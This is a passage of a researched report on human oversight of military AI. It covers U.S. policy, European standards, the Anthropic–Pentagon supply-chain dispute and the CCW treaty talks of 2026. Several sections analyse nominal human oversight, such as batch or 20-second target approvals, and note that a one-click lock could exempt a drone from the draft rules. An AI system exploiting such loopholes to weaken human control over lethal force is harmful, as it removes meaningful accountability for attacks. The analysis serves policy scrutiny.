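NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier could not, for example, change a targeting program's confidence threshold without that approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

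It is less clear whether the clause forbids a supplier from writing limits on use into a contract, and the memorandum does not resolve this. A contractual limit does not switch anything off, but a company that could enforce it in court might be able to prevent a particular use.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new military command to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic weapons. It is to have "service-like authorities" and a four-star commander, and is to begin work by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Under a memo of 30 November, the team must consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of December and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, Hegseth can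 delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The command's approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers, and to keep adapting them. Hegseth wants soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs to work together in short cycles. This pace could conflict with Directive 3000.09, which applies to every part of the department. If engineers retrained an autonomous drone's target recognition every two weeks to keep up with changes in enemy camouflage, each change would need appropriate testing, and one that took the drone well outside its approval would need two new rounds of senior review. The revised directive may show whether the department will put fast updates ahead of testing and review.

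### British, French, German and Dutch standards

European governments use stronger language than the Pentagon, but their standards may permit many of the same weapons. The British Ministry of Defence's June 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can meet this requirement by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its limits beforehand.

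In April 2021, the French defence ministry's ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, which could change their own rules of operation and act without any assessment by military command. It considered partially autonomous lethal weapons acceptable under certain conditions, even if commanders delegate tasks such as identifying and engaging targets to them within a set framework.

The German coalition agreement of 2021 rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are completely outside human control. The Dutch government adopted "meaningful human control" as its standard in 2016 on the advice of two expert bodies. Those bodies held that people exercise much of this control in the wider targeting process, when they choose the targets and the weapon and plan the attack. This approach is close to Ekelhof's.

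Suppose a drone searches ten square kilometres of open country for missile launchers, attacks any it recognises within half an hour and cannot be recalled.

| Country | Would its standard allow the drone? |
|---|---|
| United States | Yes, after senior review |
| United Kingdom | Probably, if limits on area, time and targets are enough human involvement |
| France | Probably, as a partially autonomous weapon that cannot change its own rules |
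| Germany | Possibly, because a person sets its limits and it is not completely outside human control |
| Netherlands | Possibly, if people exercised enough control when they planned the attack |

The French and German standards sound the strictest, but they rule out an extreme kind of weapon that no commander is likely to want. The Dutch standard could rule out more weapons, depending on how much planning Dutch officials consider meaningful.

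### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the facts of their later dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. These two restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not technically enforce them or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

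In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company's concerns were understandable but that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company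 a supply chain risk. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received that designation before.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
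| Early ruling | 26 March: preliminary injunction for Anthropic | 8 April: court refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on nearly all claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

The April order and the California injunction concerned separate designations, although the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes the order as undoing the injunction.

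In August the California judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and had based their case on a loss of trust in the company. The judge also noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called it a risk. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), observers expected the government to appeal.

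The Washington judges reached a different result under the other law. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a security risk, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on the small AI news site Bot Mutiny. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what might count as a risk.

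On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law.

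### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon after Anthropic refused. According to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, the agreement refers to existing policy requirements for human control. A clause that only refers to existing policy adds little to that policy. Anthropic wanted a much stronger restriction that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare even where Pentagon policy allowed it.

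The agreement's effect could also depend heavily on which version of the policy applies. If the agreement fixes the rules as they stood when OpenAI signed, the 2023 directive's requirements would still apply to OpenAI's models even if the Pentagon later weakened the directive. If the agreement follows whatever policy is in force, the Pentagon could loosen OpenAI's terms by revising its own directive.

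### A supplier or an elected government

The government's best argument is about democracy. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that military authority belongs to the president and the Department of War, "not a tech company", in a statement quoted by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's management. If an army depends on a company's software, the company's restrictions can affect how the army fights. Anthropic's restrictions may seem humane, but another supplier could forbid the use of its software to defend an ally.

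Company contracts also raise a practical worry, because a commander can't renegotiate one in the middle of a mission. According to the Congressional Research Service, Claude was reportedly used in the January 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. When Anthropic reportedly asked how the Pentagon was using its model, officials feared that the company might object to some operations. The appeals judges gave weight to a similar concern in April, when they declined to manage how the department obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", MeriTalk reported.

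Anthropic's best argument is that it knows its product. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He told officials that the restrictions came from knowledge of how Claude behaves and fails, not from doubts about their military expertise. An aircraft manufacturer can similarly certify a maximum load without taking command of the air force. Anthropic also denied that it was exercising a veto, since the Pentagon could buy a different model. Its lawyer made this point in court, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

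The democratic argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to choose another supplier, which the California judge agreed it was free to do, but a weaker reason to punish a company for declining to sell on the Pentagon's terms. NSPM-11's ban on disabling systems would not have resolved the dispute, because Anthropic could not disable Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it.

The reliability argument supports restricting autonomous weapons only while models remain too unreliable for them, and Amodei accepted that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". The argument is weaker against surveillance, because a perfectly reliable model could still be used to spy on millions of people. Whether the state should do that is a political question, and an elected legislature has a better claim to answer it than a company or a defence secretary. But as of April 2026, Congress had not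 legislated on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on their reliability, so allowing "any lawful use" left many of the limits to the department itself.

Even Anthropic's restriction would not have ruled out nominal oversight, because it covered lethal autonomous warfare, whereas in Maven a person orders each strike. An officer who approved targets in batches without checking them would arguably have complied.

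### What commanders still decide

Directive 3000.09 requires commanders to use a weapon in line with its design, testing and approval, and with appropriate care under the law of war. The Lieber Institute article interprets the directive's standard as requiring, in practice, that people can understand a weapon, intervene in its operation and override it when necessary. This goes further than the directive's text, which requires procedures for switching functions off but does not require that an operator be able to call off every attack.

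The US argues that this flexibility suits different situations. A system that defends a base against drones may need less human input during an attack than a munition circling over a city. That is reasonable, but it leaves the commander, who is also responsible for the pace of the campaign, to judge what is appropriate. The directive sets no minimum time for reviewing a target, no maximum number of targets per reviewer and no rate at which reviewers must catch planted errors. It also does not cover decision-support software, so it would not have required anyone to heed the reported warnings before the Minab strike.

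A Senate defence bill would close part of this gap. According to NOTUS, it would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not specify what that judgment involves. Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing the central role of human decisions into law. The Lieber Institute article recommends more specific safeguards, including minimum review protocols, software that better explains its output and stricter control for high-risk functions.

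Commanders can set limits without waiting for Congress. The commander of the six analysts could set a minimum time for judging each proposal and cap the number of proposals per hour. But under the directive, the next commander could drop both limits.

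## Treaty negotiations and the positions of states

A treaty would be harder to undo than a commander's limits, which a successor can drop, or a government's own policy, which it can revise. It could also reassure an army that fears being the only one to keep human review. States have discussed rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. By December 2026 they had agreed on a working description of these weapons and on a general need for human judgment, but not on whether the rules should be binding.

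### From guiding principles to a draft

After informal early talks, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which drafts possible rules, began work in 2017 and adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019. The United States helped write them, according to the Lieber Institute. Under these principles, international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people cannot delegate to machines the responsibility for obeying it. The principles do not specify what form human involvement should take, so governments with very different views could accept them.

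The GGE's 2023 report was somewhat more specific. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group called on states to limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, and to train operators. Later that year the CCW's members told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a non-binding declaration, so governments that wanted a treaty and those that opposed one could both agree to this mandate. The group then met for 30 days over three years, under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch.

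The UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, has meanwhile passed yearly resolutions. Its 2025 resolution, *A/RES/80/57*, reaffirms that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law, but also recognises that new technologies could help protect civilians. At the committee stage, 156 states voted for it. Stop Killer Robots (2025), the international campaign for a treaty, stressed that the resolution asked the CCW's members to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiation". In October 2026, 163 states voted for that year's resolution. These votes show broad concern, but General Assembly resolutions do not bind armies, and a government can vote for future negotiation without committing to any particular rule.

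### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) is the draft as it stood on 18 December 2025. It describes such a system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator". Under this description, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person has only set the target's parameters.

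The draft takes what diplomats call a two-tier approach, prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. It prohibits the use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. It also prohibits armies from using a weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires.

For the weapons that remain, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep their use and effects lawful. The first two words let the form and amount of control vary with the situation. The draft lists five measures that states should take:

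- Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations.
- Limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- Prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention.
- Make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can deactivate or destroy itself.
- Confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

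These measures resemble the requirements of Article 36 and of Roff and Moyes, but they contain no numbers. A state could comply with the second measure by limiting a drone to 30 minutes or to 30 days. The draft also calls for states to provide understandable interfaces and to reduce automation bias "as much as possible", but it does not require them to measure how often their operators catch a machine's errors.

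### What changed in September 2026

The GGE adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. At a meeting the following week, delegates described what had survived the negotiations. The UN's speech-recognition software produced the transcript of that meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, which is not an official record, but several delegations listed the same losses.

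| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report | What campaigners wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" | Human control as well as human judgment, and a ban on systems that inherently lack them |
| Weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit | Prohibits their use | No explicit prohibition | Systems that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable |
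| Changes to the mission by the system | Only with human intervention, if significant | No such requirement | Only a human can change targets and mission |
| Systems that target people | No specific ban | No specific ban | A ban |

Some of the lost language had been removed and restored before. In January, Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the December draft no longer included language on effects being predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to Ireland, predictability, reliability and traceability were back in the draft of 5 June but were removed again in the last days of negotiation. Explainability matters most to people like the operator who approved the strike on the van.

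The new word order also changes what "human" describes. In "human judgement and control", it applies to both nouns, while in "control and human judgment" it applies only to the second. Israel told the GGE that the old phrase invited people to read it as ongoing human control while the system operates, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs. A built-in limit on where a drone can fly, for instance, controls the drone without anyone watching it. Greece preferred the original wording but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

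They may do so "directly or indirectly". Bangladesh feared that these words would allow human involvement to become "merely remote or procedural", which is close to a definition of nominal oversight. However, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which wants strict rules, agreed that the law does not always demand direct control over the weapon. In its view, people must control the weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack. Someone who sends a drone over an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes may have that control without supervising the drone. The new wording may therefore be as strong as the old, but governments can satisfy it more easily on paper.

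### How consensus shapes the wording

Under the CCW's consensus rule, any member can block a decision. In den Bosch gave an example of the consequences on 3 September, when he explained to delegates why he had deleted a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt partly with manufacturing. The December draft's paragraph on manufacturing said that states "shall refrain" from making or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. In den Bosch said that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. According to the United Nations transcript, he removed the paragraph and left the matter to future negotiations because neither verb was acceptable to everyone.

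The need for consensus also encourages wording that governments can interpret differently. Israel considers that people can exercise judgment when they design a system, set its operating limits, plan a mission and decide to activate the system. Bangladesh wanted judgment to remain meaningful in the circumstances where an army uses force. Both can accept "control and human judgment". Türkiye put its interpretation on record hours before the report was adopted. According to the United Nations, it would join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations, that "must" reflected only each state's existing duties, and that nothing required constant direct human control.

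Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Such tactics work because states that want rules have a deadline, and a state content with no agreement can wait for it to pass. Geith's *Lowest Common Denominator* (2026), a text analysis of the CCW negotiations, found that several great powers consistently oppose new regulation and that weaker states respond by forming coalitions. Together, these patterns hinder the gradual trading of concessions that researchers usually expect under consensus rules.

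The rule does have the advantage that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all accepted the September report, including its statement that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. But that statement does not close the responsibility gap, because it does not specify which person a court should hold responsible. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that real accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapon.

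### A ban on systems that target people

The draft never included campaigners' most important demand, a prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), written before the last session, calls for this prohibition and objects that states had not addressed these weapons. It also warns that focusing on legal compliance could obscure the broader importance of human control over force. According to the dignity argument, for instance, a machine that killed only lawful targets would still wrong the people it killed.

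There is also the practical argument that it is harder to tell whether a person is a lawful target than whether a tank is. The ICRC similarly distinguishes between objects. It wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and to exclude those that are military only because of their use, purpose or location. A house that fighters use as a base is in the second group, and it becomes civilian again when they leave.

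In its statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (1 September 2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it, and accepted that a ban on targeting people could wait for treaty negotiations. This was a reasonable compromise as long as the draft kept its other safeguards. Three days later, the Group of Governmental Experts adopted a weaker version of the draft.

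Negotiators would still have to settle what counts as targeting a person. A drone whose software searches only for military trucks will usually kill the driver. If the ban covered this drone, it would cover many weapons aimed at vehicles. If it did not, armies could keep killing people with autonomous weapons by programming them to search for vehicles. The ban would also not cover a program like Lavender, which reportedly listed people as targets but left approval to officers.

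### Prohibit some weapons and regulate the rest

The ICRC and a majority of the CCW's 128 members want a binding two-tier treaty. The ICRC would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict all others. It considers the limits on targets, time and area a mandatory minimum. Austria argues that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way. New Zealand expects a treaty to strengthen compliance with existing law. Brazil, speaking for 47 states, and Algeria, speaking for the African members, called in September for negotiations based on the GGE's text.

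These governments disagree on some points. Switzerland would accept a mix of binding and non-binding rules, and Norway wants the negotiations to produce practical guidelines as well as prohibitions. France would support a mandate to negotiate, but was ready to settle for one that everybody could accept.

### Existing law or voluntary norms

Russia sees no convincing case for new prohibitions or restrictions on weapons that use artificial intelligence. It argues that humanitarian law already covers them and that they can do less harm in war. It accepts human control as an important means of complying with the law, but wants each state to decide its form. Russia is right that the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution already apply. But these rules don't set how long an officer must look at a target, and if each state decides that for itself, an army can define control as its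 existing practice.

The United States prefers voluntary norms. At home its standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", and in Geneva it has opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control", according to the Lieber Institute. But it praised the September text for explaining how control and human judgment help armies comply with the law. It wants experts to work out in more detail how existing rules apply and when states should review a modified weapon, and it proposes that governments exchange information on their own practice. Such exchanges could be useful because outsiders know so little about how armies review targets, but they would be voluntary, so an army whose officers approve targets in 20 seconds would not have to report it.

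### China, India and Israel

China supports rules in principle but defines the weapons to be banned very narrowly. In a 2022 working paper, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons by five characteristics: they are lethal, no human intervenes at any point while they operate, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, and they can learn to exceed what people expect of them. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, the ban would not cover a weapon with an off switch. It would cover very few weapons that an army would want, and China could support it while building most kinds of autonomous weapon. In September 2026 China welcomed the GGE's report and called for a mandate that all members could accept, without saying whether the result should be binding.

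India considers the CCW the right forum because it includes the major military powers, but wants the group to keep deliberating. It worries that rules could hold back legitimate research or stigmatise new technology, and points out that states face different security situations. It also wants governments to use the group to compare how they apply the agreed elements at home.

Israel objected mainly to any wording that might imply continuous supervision. It also wanted the text to refer only to humanitarian law, because a broader reference to international law could bring in obligations from other fields, such as human rights. After the report was adopted, Israel emphasised that the result left open what kind of instrument might follow. All three countries can therefore endorse the GGE's text without accepting that it should lead to a treaty.

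### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had circulated a paper whose options ranged from continuing the existing discussions to negotiating an instrument. A group of seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the effort to negotiate a binding protocol, which would be a new treaty attached to the CCW. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing law was enough, according to Jurist.

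Because of the consensus rule, the conference did not authorise treaty negotiations. It gave the GGE a mandate to draw up an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will not decide whether the instrument should be binding until the end of the mandate, after the group has made a recommendation.

The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward", whereas the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. The New Indian Express headline *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) likewise emphasised progress, while Jurist reported that the conference had fallen short. The new mandate goes further than the last one, because the group must now work on an instrument rather than only on elements of one. But governments that oppose a treaty can still block a binding result in 2028, as they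 did in 2026. The missing decision may also affect the drafting, because governments that do not know whether the text will bind their armies have good reason to weaken it in case it does.

In den Bosch had already said in March that states would realistically miss the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a binding treaty, ThePrint reported. If the group uses its full two years, a treaty could not enter into force before 2029, even if everyone agreed to one, because governments would still have to adopt and ratify it.

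Counts of support depend on the question asked and which states are included. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the total halfway through the conference, which according to Jurist includes states that were only open to negotiating. The campaign's August paper gave a figure of 130, which covers every country that has ever expressed support, including some outside the CCW. It also put the number of CCW members ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text at 66. None of these figures records votes for a treaty, because no treaty has been put to a vote.

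### A treaty outside the CCW

Article 8 of the Convention gives supporters of a treaty one alternative to waiting for consensus. A state can propose a new protocol in writing, and if at least 65 of the 128 members, a majority, agree, the UN must convene a conference open to all states. The 66 members ready to negotiate would be just enough if they all agreed to this procedure. However, Article 8 also requires states to adopt a protocol in the same way as the Convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. An opponent could therefore argue that it still has a veto at the conference.

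A group of states could avoid that problem by negotiating separately, as the supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in 1997, or by asking the General Assembly to open negotiations by majority vote. They could then restore the paragraphs removed in the GGE, ban systems that target people and set a minimum standard for human review.

A treaty negotiated in a separate forum would probably not include the most important military powers. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban treaty, and several European countries have recently left it. Singapore warned in September that a treaty without the states most capable of building autonomous weapons would hardly be effective. South Korea and India also fear that parallel forums would produce conflicting rules.

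Whether a treaty can work without some states depends on its purpose. If it is meant to reassure two rival armies that neither will drop human review, it fails unless both join. A treaty among willing states could still stop its members from buying certain weapons, make those weapons harder for manufacturers to sell, and give courts and campaigners a standard for judging non-members. It could also put its members at a disadvantage against an enemy that has not joined. This risk is smaller for a rule that takes little time to follow, such as a requirement to look at new imagery of a fixed site, than for a ban on weapons that keep fighting when an enemy jams their communications links.

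### Would the text cover a nominal approver?

The GGE's text applies to weapons that work without human intervention, so it may not cover semi-autonomous weapons if an operator's approval counts as intervention. An earlier draft also covered systems "that require only nominal human input after activation", according to Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), which welcomed the clause as a safeguard against loopholes and bad-faith interpretations. By December 2025, the text no longer included that clause.

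On 4 September 2026, In den Bosch read out how the group understood its final description. What matters is what a system is *capable* of doing, not the purpose for which someone designed it. A weapon falls outside the description if it attacks a specific group of targets that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation. If they give it only a class of targets and the system chooses among them, the description applies. On this reading, the text would probably treat familiar arrangements as follows:

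| Arrangement | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A drone patrols a road and attacks any military truck it recognises | Yes | The system chooses individual trucks from a class |
| A drone attacks a tank formation that a commander has identified | Probably not | People determined the specific group |
| An operator studies and approves each target of a drone that could also attack alone | Probably | The drone's capability counts, even if nobody uses it |
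| An operator has 20 seconds to approve each target of a drone that cannot attack without approval | Probably not | The approval is a human intervention |
| A program recommends buildings, and a pilot bombs the ones an officer approves | No | The weapon does not select the target |

The third and fourth rows show an odd result, in which the text covers the drone whose operator studies every target but not the one whose operator clicks without looking. This happens because the text classifies a machine by its capabilities, not by how well its operator decides. A manufacturer could exempt a drone from the rules by adding a lock that requires one click per target, even if the click adds almost no human control.

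In den Bosch's explanation leaves room for a stricter interpretation, that an officer who approves a program's list in batches has not "determined" the targets because the program did. But a government that wanted to keep its weapon outside the rules would reply that approving a list is a way of determining what is on it. Ireland and Colombia have treated his statement as an important guide to the text, but it is not part of the text.

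Restoring the 2024 clause would help only partly. It concerned human input *after* activation, so it could apply to a drone that needs human approval in flight. It would probably not apply to an officer at a headquarters who approves a list before anyone launches a weapon, which is how +972's sources described the use of Lavender. It also would not have affected the strike in Minab, where people reportedly sent a missile to fixed coordinates. Decision-support systems would need separate rules. States can discuss this software along with weapons at summits on military AI, such as the one Spain hosted in February 2026, but they do not negotiate treaties there.

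When the GGE meets again in 2027, it could close more of the gap by defining human intervention. For example, an approval could count as human intervention only if the operator has access to the evidence, enough time to examine it and a real chance to refuse. Israel and the United States would probably object to a fixed standard, and any one member could keep it out of the text.
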